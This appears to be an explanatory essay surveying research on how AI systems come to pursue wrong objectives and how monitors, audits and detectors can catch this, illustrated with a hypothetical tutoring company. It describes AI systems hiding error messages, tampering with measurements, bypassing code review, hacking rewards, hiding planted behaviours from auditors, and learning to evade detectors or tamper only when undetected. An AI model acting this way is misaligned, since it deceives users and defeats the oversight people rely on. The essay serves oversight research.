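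| Model | Forecast (well prepared / others) | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% / 40% | 63% / 37% |
| Second, retrained on those results | 63% / 37% | 63.9% / 36.1% |
| After many rounds | 64.3% / 35.7% | 64.3% / 35.7% |

In the last row, the forecasts match the results exactly, and retraining would produce the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. A team that compared forecasts with outcomes would see a small early error disappear, and the overall pass rate would stay at 50 percent. But the forecasts have lowered the less prepared students' results by more than 4 points.

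A model can also reduce its error by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues define performative risk as a model's average error on the outcomes it brings about. With squared error, the risk in this example is 0.230 in the last row of the table and reaches its minimum, 0.225, when the company forecasts 75 and 25 percent. The actual pass rates are then 67.5 and 32.5 percent, so the forecasts are less accurate as probabilities, but the results are more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In their review of the field, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning from steering, and the lower risk here comes from steering.

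A good match between forecasts and outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a system is doing no harm. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which repeated retraining leads to the highest possible performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes yet make predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true results. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions that the problem is more than Goodhart's law. In the tutor example, the harm occurs even though the company only wants accurate forecasts.

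### Selection for easier users

A system can benefit from its effect on people without planning. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning algorithm will exploit this effect. Their main example is a news recommender that predicts what readers will click. Its accuracy can improve because it gets better at predicting or because its readership becomes easier to predict. Developers might hope to prevent the second by making the recommender myopic, which means training it only on immediate results.

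The researchers tested this hope with a simple game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A myopic agent learns only from the current round, so it should defect, and it did when trained with a standard method.

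Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. Agents in large populations often came to cooperate, although each still learned only from the current round. Those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at selection time, so the algorithm copied them.

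Another myopic algorithm kept cooperating in three of five runs without any selection, so selection wasn't the only cause. The algorithm's current move was usually the same as its previous one, so it attributed the previous move's benefit to the current move.

In a simulated news service, selection made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove some kinds of reader away faster. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent caused more change with selection than without it. Moving each learner between copies of its environment, to keep it from benefiting from its own earlier influence, largely worked in the game but not in the news service.

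The researchers programmed recommendations to change readers in this simulation, so it can't show how strong the effect is among real readers. It does show that the company could select for influence by accident. If the company runs 20 versions of the tutor for a month and keeps those with the happiest students, it may keep a version that makes students easier to please, even if that version was trained only on star ratings from individual sessions.

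### When people's tastes change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of influence in a simulation where the researchers could observe users' true tastes. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected to be easier to satisfy. The researchers compared a myopic recommender with two trained to maximise engagement over a longer period. One of these two also earned reward for choosing items that would have suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

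The table values each recommender's choices according to three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to value the choices | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term with the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A platform that tracked engagement would have chosen the ordinary long-term recommender. Waiting longer wouldn't have revealed a problem, because users valued what it showed them. They valued it because their tastes had changed, and judged by their original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value.

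Real platforms can't observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to estimate them from past choices. The model ranked the two long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated the ordinary one, valuing it at 1.28 by users' original tastes instead of −0.08. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change tastes, and they note that not every real setting has this property.

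### Whose judgement should count?

Suppose a student gives a demanding session 4 stars and an easy one 3. After a month of easy sessions, the student comes to prefer them and would give an easy session 5 stars and a demanding one 2. The table shows the average value of six months of each kind of session. The first row assumes that a student who has only demanding sessions keeps their original tastes.

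| | Demanding sessions | Easy sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stars the student actually gives | 4 | 4.7 |
| Value by the student's original tastes | 4 | 3 |
| Value by the student's altered tastes | 2 | 5 |

The easy tutor gets higher ratings, and a student who has used it for six months will sincerely defend it. An exam might show that this student learned less, but the tutor may also have changed how much the student cares about the exam.

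*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to judge a system whose users change. The table applies them to the tutor.

| Whose judgement counts | Reason to use it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The student at each moment | That student is the one having the lesson | Rewards changing tastes if the gains last long enough |
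| The student at the end | People often judge better in retrospect | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| The student at the start | Seems to remove the reward for changing tastes | Can lock in whatever the student first wanted |
| The student as they would have become without the tutor | Allows tastes to develop naturally | Gives no credit for improvements only the tutor could bring |
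| The student at each moment, provided the tutor doesn't alter how tastes would have developed | Rules out influence | May leave the tutor with little to do |
| The student in the current session, ignoring later ones | Gives no credit for later effects | Some influence pays off immediately |
| The student with one set of tastes that somebody has chosen as correct | Works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to make the choice |
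| Every version of the student | No version is worse off than without the tutor | May rule out every tutor |

The case for judging later is that people learn from experience. A student who hated algebra and now enjoys it may be grateful to a tutor that ignored the early complaints. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles judging at the end, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Hindsight feedback has the same weakness if people acquire new tastes as well as new information during the delay.

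Relying on the student's earlier judgement protects against that kind of persuasion, but it can be just as harmful. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user named Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. Optimising for those wishes would encourage that thinking, even if he would later have questioned it. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would keep him in a life he dislikes.

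Requiring every version of the student to benefit avoids choosing between them, but it can be very restrictive. Suppose working without a tutor is worth 3.8 by either set of tastes. Demanding sessions fail the test because they are worth only 2 by the altered tastes, and easy sessions fail because they are worth only 3 by the original ones. A half-and-half mixture is worth 3.5 by both, so it fails too. The company would have to withdraw the tutor, even though each version of the student would benefit from one of the two kinds of session.

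Carroll and colleagues conclude that no objective they examined avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution. A monitoring team can still test whether the new tutor changes what students want from lessons. It can ask students what they want before they start and again later, and ask the holdout the same questions. If only the new tutor's students come to prefer easy work, the tutor probably caused the change. A higher satisfaction score wouldn't show whether the change is good for them, which is a question about education.

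### What the evaluator doesn't see

An AI system can earn the same approval by influencing people or by influencing evidence. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind imagined asking an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The assistant might persuade the user to want a different restaurant, or it might hack the booking system and replace someone else's reservation with the user's. In both cases the user gets a table and gives a thumbs-up.

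The hacked booking earns approval because the user sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem, called partial observability. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. If the user sees no error message and believes there is an 80 percent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20 percent chance that the installation failed, the result looks worth −1. The user will prefer it to a failure with a visible error message, and training on that preference teaches the assistant to hide errors.

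Lang and colleagues define two errors. If G is the true value of what happened and B is its expected value according to the user's beliefs, then

overestimation = max(0, B − G) and underestimation = max(0, G − B).

Hiding the error message raises overestimation from 0 to 4. They call this deceptive inflation. A system can also spend effort correcting an unfairly low impression, which they call overjustification. Suppose a tutoring session is worth 5 but looks worth 3 to a teacher who reads the log. If the tutor spends ten minutes of the session writing a detailed account of it, the session might look worth 4, but its actual value might also fall to 4 because the student gets ten fewer minutes of teaching.

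Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any policy produced by training that falls short of the true optimum must inflate its performance, overjustify its behaviour, or do both. The main assumptions are that the situation completely determines what people see and that training fully optimises for their choices. If developers know exactly how people form beliefs from what they see, they can sometimes correct for the missing information. In other cases, even unlimited feedback leaves the true objective ambiguous.

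Later outcomes can reveal what the evaluator missed. The user will discover the failed installation when the software doesn't open. But this works only if the system doesn't also influence the later evidence. Lang and colleagues mention a harder case that their analysis leaves out, in which an AI system manages someone's assets and also tells the owner how well the assets are doing. The tutor company would face this problem if it let the tutor mark the monthly quizzes that the company uses as a surrogate.

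### A diamond that only appears safe

If people can't see what happened, they might ask the system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the system's answer may not help. It describes an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. One model predicts what the cameras will show, and a planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions protect the diamond, while others tamper with the cameras so that a theft wouldn't appear on screen.

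The prediction model may contain the information that somebody has tampered with a camera, because predicting the footage correctly requires it. The difficulty is training the model to report such facts honestly. People can reward correct answers only when they can check them, and in those cases an honest answer usually matches what a human observer would conclude from the cameras. Training therefore can't distinguish a model that reports where the diamond is from one that reports where an observer would think it is. Their answers differ only after undetected tampering, when nobody knows which answer to reward.

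For the tutor company, exam results correspond to the footage and understanding to the diamond. If the tutor has obtained the questions, more exam results won't show whether students understand the subject, just as more footage from the same camera won't show whether the diamond is still there if someone has put a photograph in front of the lens. The company would need an independent check, such as an unannounced interview about the subject.

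In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, later proposed looking at why a model predicts a good result. In its example, a diamond normally appears on camera because it is still in the vault. If a model predicts the same footage for a different reason, people can treat the case as suspicious without knowing exactly what happened.

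### Tests of tampering detection

Measurement tampering means making several measurements look good without producing the result they are meant to record. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test whether a language model can help to detect it. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where some successes are fake. Developers might get trusted data from an early period when they still understood everything the system did.

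One dataset presents the diamond example as a short computer program. The program creates a vault containing a diamond, and then a protector and a robber each take several actions. Three measurements cover the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake success, the protector alters the shine and description measurements, and the robber then swaps the diamond for a rock of the same hardness, so all three measurements look normal.

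The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40 percent were real successes and 10 percent were fake ones, so one in five apparent successes was fake. The data didn't label which ones were fake. Roger and colleagues scored the detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

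Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum. The diamond task was easy for a model with access to the true answers, so the difficulty came from having to learn about tampering without any confirmed examples, not from programs too complicated for the model to understand.

Another dataset was closer to outcome monitoring. GPT-4 wrote stories about AI systems with a profit target and a deadline, and predicted what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing transactions. In some stories, the AI system forged evidence instead of making the money. In others, it made the money by theft or hacking, so a detector couldn't detect forgery just by looking for bad behaviour.

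The researchers wrote or generated the tampering in these datasets rather than training a system to tamper. A system that learned to tamper for reward might find methods that look less like the examples. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested many detectors that rely on a model's internal features, using language models that behave unusually in certain situations. Some detectors worked well on particular tasks, but none was effective across every model and task. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but need improvement before high-stakes use.

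A moderately good detector could still be useful if fake successes are common. Suppose it catches 80 percent of fake successes and wrongly flags 10 percent of real ones. If 200 of 1,000 apparent successes are fake, it flags 160 of them along with 80 real successes, and about 5 percent of the successes it doesn't flag are fake. But if only 10 in 1,000 are fake, it flags 8 of them along with 99 real ones, so more than nine in ten investigations of flagged successes would find nothing wrong.

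### Does a longer horizon help?

A company worried about short-term tricks might judge its systems over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues explained in 2024 why this can reduce or increase harmful influence. In the tutor example, changing the student's tastes loses the tutor one star in the first month and gains it one in each later month. A tutor that maximises stars over one month will therefore give demanding sessions. Over two months the totals are equal, and over three or more the tutor earns more stars by changing the student's tastes.

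Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case in which a user has one of two sets of tastes and can change irreversibly from the first to the second. If the changed user gives a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user could, causing the change is optimal when the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon also lets a system learn ways of influencing users that take many steps.

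Clickbait has the opposite pattern, because it raises clicks at first but later reduces users' trust in the platform. That loss falls outside a short horizon, but a recommender with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon therefore helps with harm that eventually lowers the score, but can make things worse if the harm eventually raises it.

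The horizon can also change after training. Dragan describes a coding model that earns approval when reviewers accept its changes to a program. During training, its best strategy may be to write code whose faults reviewers won't notice. If developers later let it work for longer with less supervision, its best strategy may be to bypass the review. She expects a capable model to contain the information that people would object to these strategies, but developers don't yet have a reliable way to build that information into the objective.

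### Learning not to tamper, or not to get caught

Suppose a company rewards a coding system according to how well the software it writes performs in the first hour. This measure is often more informative than reading the code, but it also rewards software that hides errors, alters logs or fakes reports from users. Months later, the company discovers some of the tampering by talking to users directly and trains the system not to repeat it.

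A participant in an online discussion of AI and long-term planning argued that this correction could teach the system not to tamper, or only to avoid tampering that the company would later discover. Both kinds of system would do equally well on every case the company has caught, so the company may have replaced a short-term problem with one that lasts longer and is harder to see.

The same thing can happen without further training if the company discards the systems it catches tampering. Suppose it starts with 100 candidates, and its audits eventually find all tampering except the kind that one group hides.

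| Type of system | Before the audits | After the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Never tampers | 30 | 30 |
| Tampers whenever it raises the short-term score | 60 | 0 |
| Tampers only when no audit would find it | 10 | 10 |

The audits have helped by raising the share of honest systems from 30 to 75 percent. But the share that tampers undetectably has also risen, from 10 to 25 percent, while the number of known incidents has fallen to zero. There are still three honest systems for every undetectable tamperer, as there were at the start. The audits can't reveal this ratio because both types pass every one.

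Another participant doubted that companies would let this happen, because tampering would eventually hurt their profits and even a very capable system would struggle to hide all its effects. The reply was that companies might fix each visible problem with a little more training and never ask whether they had removed the cause. This seems most likely if the remaining harm falls on other people. The participant who proposed the argument was also unsure how large the problem would be, and offered 40 percent as a wild guess at the chance of significant tampering with short-term measurements if developers kept using roughly current methods.

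The essay that prompted the discussion was more optimistic. It argued that long-term planning would give AI systems little advantage, because the world is too chaotic for elaborate strategies to work reliably. Companies could therefore give each system a narrow task with a measurable short-term goal. One might write code, another test it and a third evaluate the results. People would set the overall direction, and no system would need a goal that extended to the company's distant future.

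This view has some support, because effects on late outcomes are hard to detect. In the earlier example, even a monitor built to detect a two-point change needed thousands of exam results to do so. A system trying to learn which of its actions affect results years later would face the same scarcity of data. In addition, METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was a task length of 11.3 hours, far shorter than a plan that lasts for months.

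A system can learn long-term planning without being trained on long-term outcomes. Language models already learn a good deal about how events unfold by predicting text. Krueger and colleagues' game shows that selection can favour behaviour with delayed benefits even when every learner is myopic, which supports Christiano's earlier claim that evaluations shape systems even when nobody trains on those evaluations. The game was very simple, though, and cooperation was easy to find by chance. Finding a way to deceive audits that are months away would be much harder. Dividing the work doesn't remove the difficulty of oversight, because people may have to judge a dispute between two systems that both understand the code better than they do.

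None of this evidence shows whether correcting discovered tampering mostly produces honesty or concealment. Passing more audits of the same kind wouldn't show it either, since a system that can recognise when people are observing it may behave well only then. The company would learn more by keeping some audits secret, varying their methods and leaving their results out of training. It still has to act on the results, though, and replacing a tutor that fails is a form of selection. A few replacements would have little effect on which tutors stay in use, but hundreds could gradually favour tutors that pass the secret audits without being honest.

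## Detecting a wrong objective without waiting for outcomes

The tutor company records every session, so it can check what a new tutor does as soon as students start using it, without waiting for exam results. Suppose the old tutor gives away the answer in 20 percent of sessions and the new one in 30 percent. The company would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with about 300 sessions from each tutor, which it could collect in a day. In the earlier example, detecting a two-point fall in the pass rate took 37 weeks. However, the faster check only works if the company thinks to count how often the tutors give away answers.

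### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

In 2022, Pan and colleagues found that true reward could drop suddenly as networks grew, so they looked for a way to recognise a bad policy from its actions. They published a set of test cases called Polynomaly, in which a detector gets an unknown policy and a trusted one that people have verified as acceptable. The detector has to classify the unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without access to any true rewards.

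The detector follows the unknown policy through a simulated run. At regular intervals it compares the probabilities of that policy's possible next actions, p, with the probabilities the trusted policy would give them in the same situation, q. If a is the average of p and q, the two measures of difference are

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(p, a) + ½ KL(q, a)

Hellinger distance = ½ × the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible actions.

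Suppose that when a student is stuck, the trusted tutor would give a hint with probability 0.9 and the answer with probability 0.1, while the new tutor would give each with probability 0.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.10 and the Hellinger distance about 0.11. Both would be 0 if the tutors behaved identically. The detector scores a whole run by taking either the average or the range of the differences across it.

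Pan and colleagues rated the detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as Roger and colleagues did for tampering detectors. A detector's AUROC here is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing gives 50 percent.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
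|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. In the pandemic simulation, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence did worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distance did very well. The larger pandemic policies imposed restrictions earlier, and averaging over 200 steps may have diluted a brief difference. A company whose AI system had a new kind of fault wouldn't know in advance which detector to rely on. The scores are also imprecise, because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

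The more basic problem is that these detectors measure how much the new tutor differs from the old one, so they can flag an improvement as well as a fault. They will also miss any fault that both tutors share, as a comparison with the holdout would.

### Reading the records

Language models can now read the record of what a system did and judge whether it cheated. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 records of coding agents, about half of which contained reward hacking. The hacks fell into 54 types, such as rewriting a test or extending a time limit when the program was too slow. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the records, and three software engineers reviewed them.

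The researchers gave each detector either a single record or a group of up to ten, so that in a group it could compare suspicious behaviour with normal behaviour. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45 percent on single records and 63 percent on groups. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of hacks it catches. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single records but missed most of the hacks, and it improved the most when given groups.

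Detectors were also better at identifying the type of hack when most of the group was honest. This puts a company that starts looking late at a disadvantage, because most sessions may already contain the fault by then.

Detectors often mistakenly concluded that nothing was wrong when the user in a record accepted the agent's work. A detector that does this with tutoring sessions will repeat the error in the star ratings, because it will treat a student's satisfaction as evidence of good teaching.

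By October, results looked better on average. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six language models on 5,021 examples from six of them. AUROC ranged from 81.7 to 96.2 percent, and the models wrongly flagged between 2.2 and 35.3 percent of honest examples. Among the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two sets of long records of agents using tools, including the set by Deshpande and colleagues, than on the other datasets. Those records differ from the others in several ways, so their length may not be the reason.

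Quan and colleagues also tested whether a detector can recognise hacks unlike those it was trained on. They trained a small model on five of the sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each source. Average AUROC rose from 85.9 to 89.5 percent, but on one source it fell from 86.9 to 72.9. In another test, a detector trained on open-ended examples scored 99.7 percent on new open-ended examples but 44.5 percent on multiple-choice questions, the only part of the collection that included sycophancy. Both the format and the behaviour had changed, so we can't tell which caused the failure. The tutor company shouldn't assume that a detector trained on examples of cheating in programming will recognise a tutor that flatters its students.

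Two other projects show how much these tests depend on prior definitions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces *HackBench*, which requires a monitor to identify the exact commands a research agent used to cheat. The score alone can't reveal cheating, since an honest agent might have earned the same one. The benchmark relies on a fixed list of hack types and on audited labels. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to build loopholes into games and other tasks so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent used one. This allows researchers to count exploits reliably, but only for the loopholes they built in.

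A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But Yan and Hewitt reported in October that training on a misspecified reward can make this reasoning less informative. A company that suspects it gave a model the wrong objective therefore shouldn't take innocent-looking reasoning as proof that nothing is wrong.

### Finding when the hacking starts

Training records cover a period of change, so a detector can compare early behaviour with late behaviour. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to test this. They studied training in which one language model marks another's answers against a list of criteria. Such judges often have biases that nobody has noticed, so the researchers planted one they could track:

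training score = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature might be praise for the answer itself, certain words, a particular format or a blessing.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, which paired each of the four features with two sets of tasks. Its training score kept rising while its clean score levelled off or fell. On a health benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the model's result from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

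The researchers considered hacking to have started when there was a gap between the training and clean scores and a high share of top-scoring answers had the planted feature. It started anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers early in training. If tutoring works the same way, one of the first behaviors that training exaggerates may be something good tutors already do, such as encouraging students.

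They then gave an AI agent the training records, but not the clean scores or any information about which feature they had planted. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, measured how common it was and narrowed down when it began. The table compares the best version of the agent with a monitor that judged each step separately.

| Task and planted feature | Hacking began (step) | Agent's estimate | Step-by-step monitor |
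|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Following instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Following instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Health, blessings | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |

This is some of the best evidence that a detector can find a fault without being told what to look for, although one of the agent's tools checks for typical signs of bias. The comparison still favours the agent. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real tutor's style might change in twenty ways during training, most of them harmless.

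In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before training begins, when a model will start hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of its answers are hacks. Their simulator gives each training problem probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else.

1. Draw a batch of simulated answers using the current probabilities.
2. Adjust the probabilities for all the problems, according to how hacks and correct answers affected later behaviour in earlier training runs.

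The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict what would happen to a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. On average, its prediction of a plan's median starting step was off by 11.3 percent, and its ranking of the plans correlated at 0.85 with the real order. Training the larger model five times on each plan gave a worse estimate, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, because runs of the same plan vary so much.

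A model's initial rate of hacking did not determine when hacking took over. Plans that presented easy problems first, or sampled more answers per problem, tended to make it take over sooner. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to find problem orderings that delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four simpler orderings.

The method needs earlier runs in which someone has already labelled the hacks. In these experiments the loopholes were known and a program could label the hacks. The tutor company would have to define what counts as a hacked session before it could simulate one. A better order of problems also leaves the objective unchanged, so it gains time without correcting the fault.

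### Looking inside the model

Methods that examine a model's internal calculations can reduce the need for a definition. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, GRIFT. For each answer the model gives, GRIFT calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's internal numbers would have to change to make that answer more likely. Answers that rely on a shortcut tend to have different gradients from honest ones, so GRIFT sorts the answers into two groups by the similarity of their gradients. An expert who doesn't know what the loophole is then reads 16 typical answers from each group and decides which group contains the hacks.

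In one test, researchers disguised the correct answer to a mathematics problem as the problem's identification number, so the model could copy it and still write a plausible solution. GRIFT had an F1 score of about 80 percent on both logic and coding problems. A language model that read the written solutions scored about 40 percent on logic and about 10 percent on coding.

In these tests, a strong language model played the expert and had to recognise the hacks as suspicious. That may be harder when the fault is a slightly too easy lesson. GRIFT also became less accurate when hacks exceeded 90 percent of answers, because its sorting tends to produce groups of similar size. For the same reason, it would presumably split an entirely honest tutor's sessions into two groups, and the expert would have to notice that neither was bad.

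A company with a working detector will be tempted to penalise whatever the detector flags during training. Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that the system would then be learning to evade the detector. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a detector on a model's internal states as it wrote code, then used the detector's score as a penalty. The detector kept working on the model's new behaviour, but a model trained against a simpler detector, based on the code's wording, learned to evade it. This evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and at most 360 training steps, and nobody deliberately tried to defeat the detector.

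### Looking for the objective itself

All the methods described so far look for bad behaviour. An alignment researcher has proposed looking for the objective behind it, reasoning that a system which plans must represent a goal before it can bring that goal about. An overseer with good enough tools could therefore find the goal and intervene before anything has happened. The overseer would have to be able to detect every objective the system has, judge whether pursuing each one would turn out well, and shut down or retrain the system if it wouldn't. Because objectives may change while a system is in use, the overseer would have to keep checking.

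The proposal deliberately sets aside how to build these tools, and one reader objected that it assumed too many useful abilities at once. Another doubted that a large language model's goals are separate enough from the rest of the model to find. Even if the overseer found a goal, it might be in a form that nobody could translate into a description of the result. A model that predicted the result could also mislead people, as in the diamond example.

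Suppose the tool shows that the company's tutor is trying to get students to finish the workbook. The company never rewarded that, so it has discovered a case of goal misgeneralization months before an exam could reveal it. But suppose the tool shows that the tutor is trying to earn stars. The company wrote that reward and already knew about it. Detecting this objective doesn't show whether a tutor that pursues stars will teach badly. When an objective is wrong, rather than wrongly learned, nearly all the difficulty is in the second ability, judging how things would turn out.

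No such tool exists yet, but researchers have tested how well auditors find hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

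The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models but made little difference or hurt performance with others. Several tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use.

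Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations. A tutor trained on star ratings also learns from conversations, so it may be closer to the second group, though the researchers didn't train any models on approval.

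The investigator reliably found flattery, which appears in ordinary replies. Deferring to users was harder to find, perhaps because it often shows only after several turns. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 attempts through conversation and in 41 of 64 using summaries from a separate auditing program.

These figures are generous, since every model had something to find and ten guesses allow many misses. But a company might do better with a stronger investigator, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted behaviours, which aren't quite the same as objectives. An auditor who discovers that a tutor flatters students hasn't established whether it does so because of the stars.

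### Detectors against outcomes

The table sets these methods beside the exam.

| Method | Earliest result | What the company must have first | Faults it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted tutor | When the new tutor first runs | A tutor that people have checked | Any that both tutors share |
| Monitor that reads sessions | The same day | A definition or examples of hacking | Those unlike the examples |
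| Search for when hacking began | During training | Records from early and late in training | Any present from the start |
| Prediction before training | Before training | Earlier runs with labelled hacks | Loopholes that those runs didn't contain |
| Examination of internals | During training | Somebody who can recognise a hack | Those that look like normal teaching |
| Audit of a finished model | Before release | Good guesses about what to try | Those that the questions don't bring out |
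| Exam | After six months | A comparison group | Harm to anything the exam doesn't test |

Most of the fast methods depend on someone defining what counts as reward hacking. The hospital software that predicted costs, for example, did well at its objective without cheating, so a monitor looking for reward hacking would have had nothing to flag. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by looking at patients' health.

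The company also has to decide which outcomes to measure. An algebra exam won't show whether students have lost interest in mathematics. But it is usually easier to say what students should be able to do than to list every way a tutor might fail them. One exam could reveal the effects of flattery, drilling, giving away answers, and a fault nobody has named, but the company would have to review the tutoring sessions to find out which was responsible.

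People can sometimes quickly notice a fault that nobody listed in advance. The experts who thought the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off had no test for sycophancy and didn't need to wait for consequences. The agent in CHERRL did something similar with training records. But nobody knows how reliable such discoveries are, because researchers can calculate an F1 score or AUROC only for faults that somebody has labelled.

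A detector's alarm also doesn't establish whether the behaviour is harmful. If the new tutor gives away more answers, its students may be learning less, or they may be learning more from seeing problems worked through properly. The company could know within a day how many answers the tutor gives away, but it would still need the exam results to tell which is happening.

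## Monitoring schemes for deployed systems

Exam results protect students only if someone collects them, has a baseline for comparison and can act on them. The table describes four schemes for monitoring AI systems in use. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor certain products after launch.

| Scheme | Who records what | Horizon | Comparison | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
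| AI judges at OpenAI | OpenAI looks for signs that a user's mood worsened | One conversation | Earlier in the conversation, and other models | OpenAI |
| Public incident collections | Users post faults they have noticed | Until the user notices | None | Nobody in particular |
| Article 72 | The provider tracks performance, partly with customers' data | The system's lifetime | The Act's requirements | The provider |
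| Government monitoring (a proposal) | Companies record use; governments and researchers record incidents and effects on society | Potentially years | For example, regions with more and less AI use | Governments |

### Reading users' reactions

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI models at OpenAI search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The models then look for anything ChatGPT did that might explain the change, and group the cases by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

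Some of these faults would be hard to find without the user's reaction. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. The judges also found known differences between models without being told to look for them, such as GPT-5 sounding less warm than GPT-4o.

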